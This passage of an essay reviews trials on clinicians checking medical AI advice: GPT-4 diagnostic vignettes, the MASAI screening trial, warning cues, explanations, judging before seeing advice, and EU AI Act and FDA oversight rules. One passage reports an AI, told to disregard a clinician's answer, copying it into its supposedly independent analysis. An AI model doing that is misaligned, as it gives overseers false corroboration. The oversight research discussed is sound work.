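*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence against synergy in medicine. In late 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their usual resources, such as medical reference websites, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from.

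The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases.

The physicians typed their own questions and never saw the answers that scored 92%. Those answers came from a prompt the researchers had refined over several attempts, whereas 9 of the 25 physicians with access to GPT-4 had used an LLM at most once before. The trial therefore shows that access to a capable model doesn't by itself give doctors the benefit of its ability. It is much weaker evidence about how well they would review a finished diagnosis.

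The size of GPT-4's lead is also uncertain. The estimate comes from three runs through six cases, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's advantage over physicians working without it was 2 to 30 percentage points. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4, because a model can list every relevant finding in seconds, while a doctor with about ten minutes per case may leave out findings she considers obvious. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model might well score higher on such cases, but that would not make doctors better at using it.

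In a later trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to improve the collaboration, using the same cases and scoring with 70 clinicians. Their customised version of GPT-4 analysed each case, compared its analysis with the clinician's, and showed where the two agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with the AI, depending on whether the clinician or the AI went first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the teams' scores.

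This is good evidence of augmentation on written cases, but not of synergy. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 trial to their design. Familiarity may also have helped, because 39% of their clinicians already used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. The new trial had no group using an ordinary chatbot for comparison. The 75% also came from clinicians who answered before seeing the AI and could then revise, so part of that group's gain may come from a second look at the case. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

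### Where combinations gain and lose

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The results are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

On average, the pair did 0.64 standard deviations better than the human alone but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The second figure varied with the task and with who was stronger:

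| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of human or AI |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 (could be due to chance) |
| Human better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than human | −0.54 |

The gain in creative tasks is uncertain because only 34 of the 370 measured effects came from them, but the difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides naturally, with a person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the human and the AI each made the whole decision, and the human then chose between the two decisions. Drafting a clinical letter is more like the creative tasks, while approving a sepsis order is more like the decision tasks.

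They argue that relative strength matters because people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which people classified pictures of birds and detected fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was equally accurate at both tasks. The table lists these experiments with the two diagnostic trials and *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, a comparison that used only five cases.

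| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, Goh and colleagues (median score) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, Everett and colleagues (mean score) | 75% | 87% | 82% or 85% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine cases (points) | 29.0 | 33.8 | 33.6 |

Only the bird classifiers achieved synergy, and only they were better than the AI to begin with. The AI was wrong 27% of the time in both of Cabrera's tasks, and the error formula shows how the results could still be opposite. If people correct 68% of its mistakes about birds and reverse 2% of its right answers, the final error rate is about 10%, as in the experiment. If they correct only 30% of its mistakes about hotel reviews and reverse 17% of its right answers, the final error rate is about 31%. These are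 only possible values of *c* and *w*, because the actual ones can't be calculated from the published accuracies.

This pattern weakens the case for human review as AI improves, because AI will outperform humans at more tasks. But an AI that beats doctors on written cases may still do worse than a doctor on a ward, where the doctor can examine the patient.

The averages are also a limited guide to hospitals. Results varied greatly between experiments, many participants were students or online workers, and the search ended before most research on LLMs appeared. In over 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between the human and the AI in advance. They showed a gain of 0.22, but with so few results it could easily be due to chance.

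People may also need to learn when the AI is wrong, and most of the experiments gave them little chance to. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found tentative evidence of better results where participants were told whether their decisions had been correct. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with synergy when participants received this feedback and with losses when they didn't. This could be why Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference overall. However, the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, so only an experiment that varies the feedback can show that it caused the improvement.

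Reviews limited to healthcare reach similar conclusions. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, which found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians working with AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 meta-analysis of LLMs by Wang and colleagues, which found possible benefits for some tasks but substantial uncertainty across outcomes.

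Strong and colleagues counted positive results in 76 of 87 healthcare studies that compared people with and without AI. This supports augmentation, though the count doesn't show how large the benefits were, and few studies measured patient outcomes. It can't settle whether there is synergy, which requires people with AI to outperform AI alone as well. Only 36 of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared people with and without AI also reported the AI's own performance.

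### The MASAI breast screening trial

The strongest evidence that AI can improve human decisions in live care comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, between April 2021 and December 2022 researchers randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the standard group, which didn't use AI, two radiologists read every mammogram.

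In the other group, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and AI software determined which ones got a second reading. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and a second radiologist read only those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

Sánchez reports the full trial's results, including those published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening.

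| Measure | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | | 44% lower |

The radiologists found 29% more cancers with the AI while doing just over half as much reading. Specificity was the same in both groups, so the gain didn't come from recalling many more healthy women.

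The effect on interval cancers is less certain. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) both reported a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading was "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a margin chosen in advance, and found that it was. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), although the researchers reported this only as a descriptive result.

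Based on the rates, the AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers might have appeared at a later screening, in which case finding them early could help. Others might never have caused symptoms, so finding them would have led only to unnecessary treatment. Finding such harmless cancers would still raise sensitivity, which here is the share of all screening and interval cancers that radiologists found at screening. The trial didn't measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

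MASAI supports Friedman's original claim, though it compared two radiologists with one or two radiologists plus an AI. It can't establish synergy because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone. If the AI alone would have found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the same specificity, the radiologists added nothing to its accuracy.

Indirect evidence suggests that the radiologists did add something. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the version of the software used in MASAI on Norwegian screening records. The software gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening, so a programme that relied on that score alone would have missed about one in eight. It also gave its top score to 45% of the mammograms from women whom the screening programme had cleared but who later had an interval cancer. The software and the radiologists therefore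 tend to miss different cancers, which makes synergy possible. However, a top score is only a reason to look harder, because most mammograms that receive one show no cancer.

### Why live screening can show a gain that vignettes do not

The results differ partly because the baselines differ. MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, while the discouraging figures from the meta-analysis compare the human-AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone. In the meta-analysis, too, humans with AI did better on average than humans without it.

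Screening mammograms is also different work from diagnosing the cases in a vignette study. A radiologist in a screening programme interprets hundreds of images a week, most of them without signs of cancer, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes. With 5 detectable cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist who reads 200 mammograms can expect to find one. Radiologists have limited attention, and MASAI's software directs more of it to the mammograms most likely to show cancer. In a vignette study, a physician who spends an hour on six difficult cases already knows that each one needs her full attention, so AI can't help her much in this way.

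In most vignette studies, the AI offers a complete answer for the doctor to accept or reject. In MASAI, it also had the separate job of deciding which patients got a second reader. That resembles the planned division of labour that Vaccaro and colleagues found in only three experiments. When the software gave a cancer a low score, the patient lost her second reader, but one reader still examined her scan. Equivalent software on the sepsis ward would rank all 1,000 patients for examination without excluding any.

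A marked image is also easier to check than an LLM's written diagnosis. Trials of live colonoscopy, another visual search, show a similar gain. Sánchez reports that in one trial of 685 patients, doctors using AI found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for doctors without it. Much of the increase came from small adenomas, and the trial didn't measure whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

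A live trial includes the AI's errors as often as they occur in practice, unlike an experiment with planted errors. MASAI's result reflects the net effect of the cancers radiologists found because of the AI and those they missed because of it. The trial needed so many women because the net difference was only 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women, far too small to detect in an experiment with a few dozen doctors.

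However, the Kenyan trial of an LLM found no significant benefit in live care, even though clinicians could examine the patient and ask further questions. To find out whether the remaining radiologist in breast screening improves on the software, researchers would have to compare interval cancers under MASAI's method with those under a method in which the AI alone clears the lowest-scoring mammograms.

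## Which ways of organising review catch more errors?

A hospital can help reviewers catch errors by changing what they see, when they see it, or which cases reach them. Two methods have the best support from randomised trials in which some of the AI's advice was wrong: putting a warning cue beside each recommendation, and making people record their own judgement before they see the advice. Neither trial involved real patients, and only the trial of warning cues involved doctors.

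Accuracy can rise because reviewers reject more wrong advice or because they accept more correct advice. A hospital that relies on reviewers as a safeguard needs them to reject wrong advice, and several of the methods below may not achieve that.

| Method | Failure it targets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Warning cues beside the advice | Trusting every recommendation equally | Randomised trial with planted errors, 72 physicians |
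| Explanations | Not knowing why the AI chose its answer | Two randomised trials, with little protection against wrong advice |
| Judging before seeing the advice | Reasoning backward from the AI's answer | Randomised trial with wrong advice, but in trainee teachers |
| Prompts about responsibility | Leaving the judgement to the machine | Randomised trial without planted errors, 96 physicians |
| Withholding advice or routing cases | Misleading advice, and attention spread too thinly | Mostly proposals, plus the MASAI breast screening trial |
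| Giving reviewers knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene | Review that cannot change the outcome | Recommendation only |

### Warning cues

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested cues in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which the physicians could consult or ignore. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations.

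One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a confidence rating for each recommendation. The rating was the mean of three LLMs' confidence scores, shown as a percentage with a coloured light. The light was red if the mean was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if all three scores were 100%.

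Across all six cases, physicians with the cues scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues made no difference when the recommendation was right, the gain on the three misleading cases was about 15 points. But a green light may also have encouraged physicians to accept good advice, in which case the gain on the misleading cases was smaller. The trial also can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the light.

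A coloured light takes a second or two to read, so most of the extra work is the checking that follows a red light. The trial's plan allowed both groups about 75 minutes for the six cases, so the improvement probably didn't depend on extra time.

The cues work only if the rating models detect the advising model's errors. Lahore University of Management Sciences names the three raters as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 in a registry entry with the same title as the paper. GPT-5.1 also produced the advice. This probably did little harm in the trial, because GPT-5.1 was rating errors that the researchers had planted. In a hospital it would be rating its own errors, and it is more likely to assign high confidence to a conclusion it has just reached.

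That confidence can change the colour of the light. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%, and the two outside models are each 75% confident in a recommendation. Their mean confidence is 75%, so the light is red. If GPT-5.1 adds a rating of 100%, the mean rises to 83% and the light turns orange.

Adding more models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models rate each recommendation, and the doctor sees a green light when all three are completely confident in it. Suppose also that each model is completely confident in 20% of wrong recommendations. If their mistakes are independent, less than 1% of wrong recommendations will get a green light (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%). If all three fail on the same cases, 20% will. A doctor who has learned to trust the green light might then catch fewer of those errors than she would with no light at all.

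Real models are probably somewhere in between, since they learn from much of the same medical text and read the same chart. On the sepsis ward, the man on steroids has a chart that looks like sepsis, so all three raters could approve his antibiotic. A hospital that uses such cues should therefore track how often green recommendations turn out to be wrong.

### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let a doctor recognise a wrong answer by its faulty reasoning. In Jabbour's experiment, marking the relevant parts of the X-ray gave doctors little protection against biased AI. Written reasons might work better, because a doctor can check the argument for a faulty step.

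*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan, either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The output included GPT-4's own errors, with none added for the study.

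| What the radiologist saw | Accuracy compared with no AI | Radiologist matched GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy most, but those who saw it matched the model's wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. Much of the gain could come from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75% when it didn't) and from radiologists accepting its right answers somewhat more often.

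Spitzer and colleagues believe the reasoning helped radiologists identify errors, because its advantage over the bare diagnosis remained after they adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct. But the reasoning had no significant benefit when all three kinds of output were right or all three were wrong. I think the trial is good evidence for asking an LLM to reason step by step, but weak evidence that doctors use the reasoning to catch the LLM's mistakes.

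The list of five diagnoses did worst, although doctors often make such lists to keep an open mind. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so the reader is less likely to think of a diagnosis that isn't on it.

Explanations often fail because the model gives reasons that support its answer. For the man on the ward, every finding the software could list would be accurate, but together they would make the wrong diagnosis more convincing. Reviewers might benefit more from a list of information the software lacks, such as what he was doing before the nurse took his pulse, but neither trial tested this.

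Explanations also take time to read. The step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the short ones. At 250 words a minute, reading the extra words takes about half a minute per case, or more than an hour for the ward's 135 alerts.

### Who should give an opinion first?

If a doctor records her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's, she doesn't have to reason backward from its answer and can compare the two.

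*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read 12 descriptions of classroom situations and chose a teaching plan and a reason for each. One group answered, saw an AI recommendation and then answered again. Another saw the recommendation before answering, and a third had no AI.

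Half of the recommendations were wrong. For example, one described a quiet student as disengaged, although the student took notes and completed the work.

| Result | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the AI's wrong answer completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice before making their own judgement did worse than the group without AI. People who made their own judgement first did about as well as that group.

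Judging first could reduce accuracy when the AI is right, because people may defend an answer they have already given. The 1-point loss in the table could easily be due to chance, but the confidence interval extends to a loss of roughly 12 points. If judging first raises accuracy by 16 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 1 point when the AI is right, it improves average accuracy if the AI is wrong more than about 6% of the time. If the loss is 12 points, the AI would have to be wrong more than about 43% of the time.

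Yan did not register the analysis in advance, and the participants were students answering multiple-choice questions. The result suggests how people respond to advice in general, but hospitals need a similar trial with clinicians.

In the closest trial with clinicians, by Everett and colleagues, overall scores didn't differ significantly between the two orders. Clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, a statistically significant difference.

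This trial doesn't contradict Yan, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI did well by itself, so the trial mostly measured how well clinicians used good advice. Seeing the AI's advice first may help when it is good and still make people more vulnerable when it is wrong. Spitzer and colleagues also cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when given before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards.

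Everett's trial also showed that an AI asked second may copy the doctor, which makes its agreement weaker evidence that the doctor is right. Clinicians who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had, even though it was instructed to disregard the clinician's answer.

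A hospital can keep the AI and the doctor from influencing each other's first answers by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's opinion, and hiding the AI's result until she has recorded her own.

Clinicians took an average of 57 seconds longer per case when they went first, though this difference could be due to chance. It grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six people who hadn't followed the instructions. Over 135 cases, the extra time would total two to three and a half hours.

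A doctor on the sepsis ward who examines a patient because of an alert already knows the software's opinion, so she can't judge independently. The hospital could instead give her a list that mixes the 135 flagged patients with 65 others, without marking which are which. But examining the 65 extra patients at 20 minutes each would take almost 22 hours, and on average they would include fewer than one septic patient the software had missed. That is too much time for routine use, though the method could work for occasional samples.

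### Reminding doctors who is responsible

If doctors defer to AI because they feel it shares the responsibility, telling them it doesn't might make them more careful. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested this in China with 96 licensed physicians and ten written cases. The physicians diagnosed each case, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons, and could revise their own diagnosis if the two differed.

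The groups differed only in the messages they saw about responsibility. One group read that the physician was fully responsible, and another read that the physician and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. The "dynamic" group saw reminders about accountability when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group saw no such messages.

| Group (24 physicians each) | Final diagnoses correct | Compared with control |
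|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 points (could be chance) |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 points (could be chance) |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | +12.5 points |

Reminders shown when the physician and the AI disagreed coincided with 30 more correct diagnoses out of 240, whereas a general statement that the physician was fully responsible made almost no difference. The reminders took little time because they appeared only in those cases, and physicians in that group reported a lower mental load. Liu and Wu warn that the effect might fade as people get used to the reminders.

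It is less clear that the reminders helped physicians catch the AI's errors. The dynamic group agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the control group, so they may have gained mainly by accepting good advice that others rejected. The equal-responsibility group also revised more often but ended up less accurate, which is hard to explain when both groups received advice from the same model. Each group had only 24 physicians, so another team should repeat the experiment with planted errors before hospitals rely on the result.

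The method also can't help when the physician and the AI make the same mistake. They agree, so no reminder appears and the system moves on to the next case.

### Showing less advice and reviewing fewer cases

A system could avoid showing the reviewer bad advice instead of helping her resist it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a strategy that withholds some of an AI's recommendations and report that it reduced automation bias. However, it is difficult to know which recommendations to withhold.

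In the Swedish ear study, correct AI suggestions improved accuracy as much as wrong ones reduced it. If that held elsewhere, withholding suggestions would improve accuracy only for groups of cases where the AI was wrong more than half the time. A developer who could identify such a group would probably try to correct the model first. Withholding suggestions makes more sense where following a wrong one is much more harmful than missing a correct one.

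Another approach is to let the AI handle the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a person. Suppose software makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. It is confident in 800 of them, which contain 8 errors, and uncertain about the other 200, which contain 42. The reviewer corrects half of the wrong answers and reverses 2% of the right ones. The error formula then gives these results:

| Cases reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors remaining |
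|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| All 1,000 | 25 | 19 | 44 |
| Only the 200 uncertain cases | 21 | 3 | 32 |

Reviewing only the uncertain fifth of cases leaves fewer errors than reviewing them all, because the reviewer skips the cases where most of the answers she overruled would have been right. She may also be more alert when about one case in five contains an error. But the uncertain cases may be hard for her too, and then she would correct fewer than half of their errors.

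With this routing, nobody sees the 8 confident errors. The steroid patient's false alert could be one of them, because nothing in his chart would lower the software's confidence. Routing therefore depends on the software's confidence being accurate for unusual patients. A hospital can check this only if people also review a random sample of the confident cases.

The MASAI breast screening trial tested a safer approach, in which a radiologist still read every mammogram, so its results don't support skipping human review in cases where the AI is confident.

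A system can also learn where people are weak. Everett and colleagues describe how Wilder and colleagues (2020) trained a model to detect breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes. The model was trained to be most accurate on the slides that pathologists most often misread, and to learn when to defer to a pathologist. Together, the model and the pathologist could do better than either alone, but a hospital would have to retrain the model as its staff and software changed.

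Routing alerts may only shift work from some staff to others. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that triage can reduce the number of alerts doctors receive while giving other staff more to do. For example, a nurse on the ward might have to examine every patient the software is uncertain about before a doctor sees the alert.

People already make similar choices without a formal system. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about overseeing coding agents. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Relying on tests this way saves reading time, but it would miss bugs like those hidden in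 the earlier programming experiment.

### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

All these methods depend on reviewers being able to act on the errors they notice. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that a clinician's involvement isn't enough by itself. Duke Health's *Comment* on their article lists four things a clinician needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and a practical ability to intervene. The table applies these to the sepsis ward and suggests how a hospital could measure each one.

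| Condition | On the sepsis ward | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The doctor knows that steroids can cause false alerts and that the software can miss patients without a fever | Show her 20 old charts and ask which ones the software got wrong |
| Time | She can examine the patient before signing the order | Record the minutes spent on each alert and the share of flagged patients she examines |
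| Authority | A night nurse may hold a dose without a senior doctor's permission | Count held doses, and ask nurses how often they wanted to hold one but didn't |
| Practical ability | The order waits long enough for someone to cancel it | Run drills and time how long staff take to stop a wrong order |

A hospital can fail one condition while meeting the other three. Suppose two doctors each spend an eight-hour shift only on alerts, which cover 135 patients. Together they have 960 minutes, or about seven per patient, but an examination takes 20. They can examine only 48 of the patients, regardless of their knowledge or authority. The hospital would have to add staff, reduce the number of alerts or accept that doctors will judge most alerts from the screen.

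The four conditions leave out motivation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar list by Sterz and colleagues, which requires overseers to have control over their own behaviour and to intend to do the job properly. An exhausted doctor may lack that control, and one who thinks the review is pointless may lack that intention.

Faas and colleagues also held workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI's marking of student tests. The experts had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline answers or on the AI's known weaknesses. The researchers didn't measure which approach caught more errors, but the workshops suggest that asking people to check everything can make them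 less motivated.

### Testing the reviewers

Measuring the four conditions shows only whether review could work. To find out how often reviewers actually catch errors, the hospital can use seeding, which means inserting known errors and counting how many the reviewers correct.

The ward doesn't need to seed false alerts, because the software already produces 95 and the hospital can identify many of them later from test results. Misses are harder to study, so staff could add the chart of a fictional patient who has sepsis but no alert, and see whether anyone notices. They could also add fictional patients whose drafted orders contain the wrong drug or dose. The pharmacy system must block these orders, and staff should tell the reviewer about each seeded case soon afterwards so that she can learn from it.

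Seeded charts test only what reviewers catch on the screen, because the patients are fictional and reviewers cannot visit them. To test bedside checks, the hospital would need to use actors as patients or carefully review real cases.

Seeding also needs many cases. If a doctor catches 15 of 30 seeded errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 31% to 69%. With one seeded order in every 100, she would have to review 3,000 orders to reach 30. More frequent seeding gives an answer sooner, but it may make her more careful than she normally is.

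Another method is to record the doctor's decision before she sees the advice, as well as her final decision. In this invented example, the doctor writes a treatment plan for each of 200 patients and then sees the order the software drafted.

| Drafted order | Patients | Her own plan was right | Her final order was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 160 | 120 | 150 |
| Wrong | 40 | 30 | 22 |
| Total | 200 | 150 | 172 |

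Without the first record, the hospital would know only that she corrected 22 of the 40 wrong orders. The record lets the hospital see that she would have got 30 of those patients right by herself, so the wrong orders made her decisions worse, and that the software still helped her overall. Writing a plan for every patient takes time and may change how she responds to the advice, so this works better for a sample of cases than for all of them.

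Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend tracking how often clinicians agree with wrong advice, how often they override it, how long they spend verifying it, and how many alerts they receive. They recommend measuring these before the software goes live, soon afterwards, and whenever the workflow changes. They describe such controls as safeguards to test rather than a proven standard, and find limited evidence that governance processes reduce harm to patients. A group of hospitals could produce that evidence by introducing one method on randomly chosen wards first, such as having clinicians make their own judgement before they see the drafted order. The hospitals could then compare how many patients on each ward received antibiotics too late or unnecessarily.

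## What do regulators require of the human, and who answers for errors?

European and American regulators want people to be able to check certain medical AI systems, but their oversight rules don't set a minimum for how many errors a reviewer must catch. European Union (EU) law will require developers to build these systems so that people can understand and stop them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leaves some software unregulated if a clinician can review the basis for its advice. If a clinician accepts the advice and a patient is injured as a result, the clinician may be held responsible for a mistake she had little chance of noticing.

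### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 has special rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. The rules on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, require developers to design these systems so that overseers can do five things. The table applies these to the invented sepsis ward, where 95 of the 135 alerts are false.

| What overseers must be able to do | On the sepsis ward |
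|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The doctor knows that the software can miss patients without a fever |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may accept a drafted order too readily |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that only about 30% of alerts are right |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | She can cancel an antibiotic order |
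| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can switch off automatic orders without interrupting other treatment |

The EU AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for a decision. But it requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias, which may not protect patients much. In the Qazi trial, wrong advice misled doctors despite their training.

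Article 14 requires safeguards that suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. It doesn't generally require a human in the loop, so a person on the loop with a working stop button might be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two qualified people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There is no equivalent rule for a cancer diagnosis or a drug dose.

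### What the developer and the hospital each have to do

The Act distinguishes the "provider", usually the developer, from the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties.

| | Provider (developer) | Deployer (hospital) |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Build in safeguards, specify safeguards for the hospital to apply, or both | Choose overseers with the competence, training, authority and support they need |
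| During use | Supply a system that people can monitor, override and stop | Follow the instructions and monitor the system |
| If a risk appears | Receive the hospital's report | Inform the provider and the authorities, and suspend use |

These duties resemble the four conditions for meaningful oversight, except that Article 26 doesn't mention time. The "support" it requires could include time, but a hospital might train its doctors, give them authority and still leave them too little time to examine patients.

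A developer can also meet part of its duty by specifying that a doctor must review every order, in which case the hospital has to provide the doctor. Neither article requires anyone to measure how many wrong orders the doctor stops.

### Which date applies to medical devices?

None of these duties binds hospitals or developers yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two dates:

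- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and education.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

Medical devices belong to the later group. The law firm Cooley lists them under 2 August 2028, a year after their original deadline. GMP Publishing's *EU* explains that the rules cover a device if the AI is the device itself or one of its safety components, and if device law requires an outside body to assess it. According to Hogan Lovells, the rules generally don't cover the simplest devices or those a hospital makes for its own use.

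Some healthcare software falls under the earlier date because of what it does. Annex III, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems for triaging emergency patients. A triage program that is also a medical device could fall under both Annex III and Annex I. Bird & Bird reports that Annex I then prevails, but the passage is about how to assess the device, so it is less certain which date applies.

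A developer that lawfully sold a model before the deadline may keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy sepsis software in 2029 that was not designed to meet Article 14.

The requirements for medical devices may also change before 2028. During the Omnibus negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into device law, but the member states' governments kept both sets of rules, according to the industry group MedTech Europe. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) had warned that Parliament's plan would leave devices with the "high-risk" label but no meaningful duties.

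A separate proposal to revise device law would again limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reports that Parliament aims to vote on the proposal in early 2027. If it passes, Article 14 may never apply directly to most medical devices.

### The FDA's exemption for software a clinician can review

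In 2016, the US Congress removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. Developers can sell such software without FDA review. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance reissued on 29 January, explains the four criteria it must meet:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It uses medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results and clinical guidelines.
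3. It gives a healthcare professional recommendations without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, inputs, method, data and test results in plain language. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. Software for urgent decisions can't qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning.

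The guidance isn't legally binding, but its examples show what the FDA plans to regulate. The left-hand column lists products for which the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules.

| Lighter regulation | Regulated as a device | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Raises an alarm for sepsis | The alarm gives a specific diagnosis for an urgent decision |
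| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours | The doctor has little time to check |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Finds abnormalities in the image itself | The software analyses an image |

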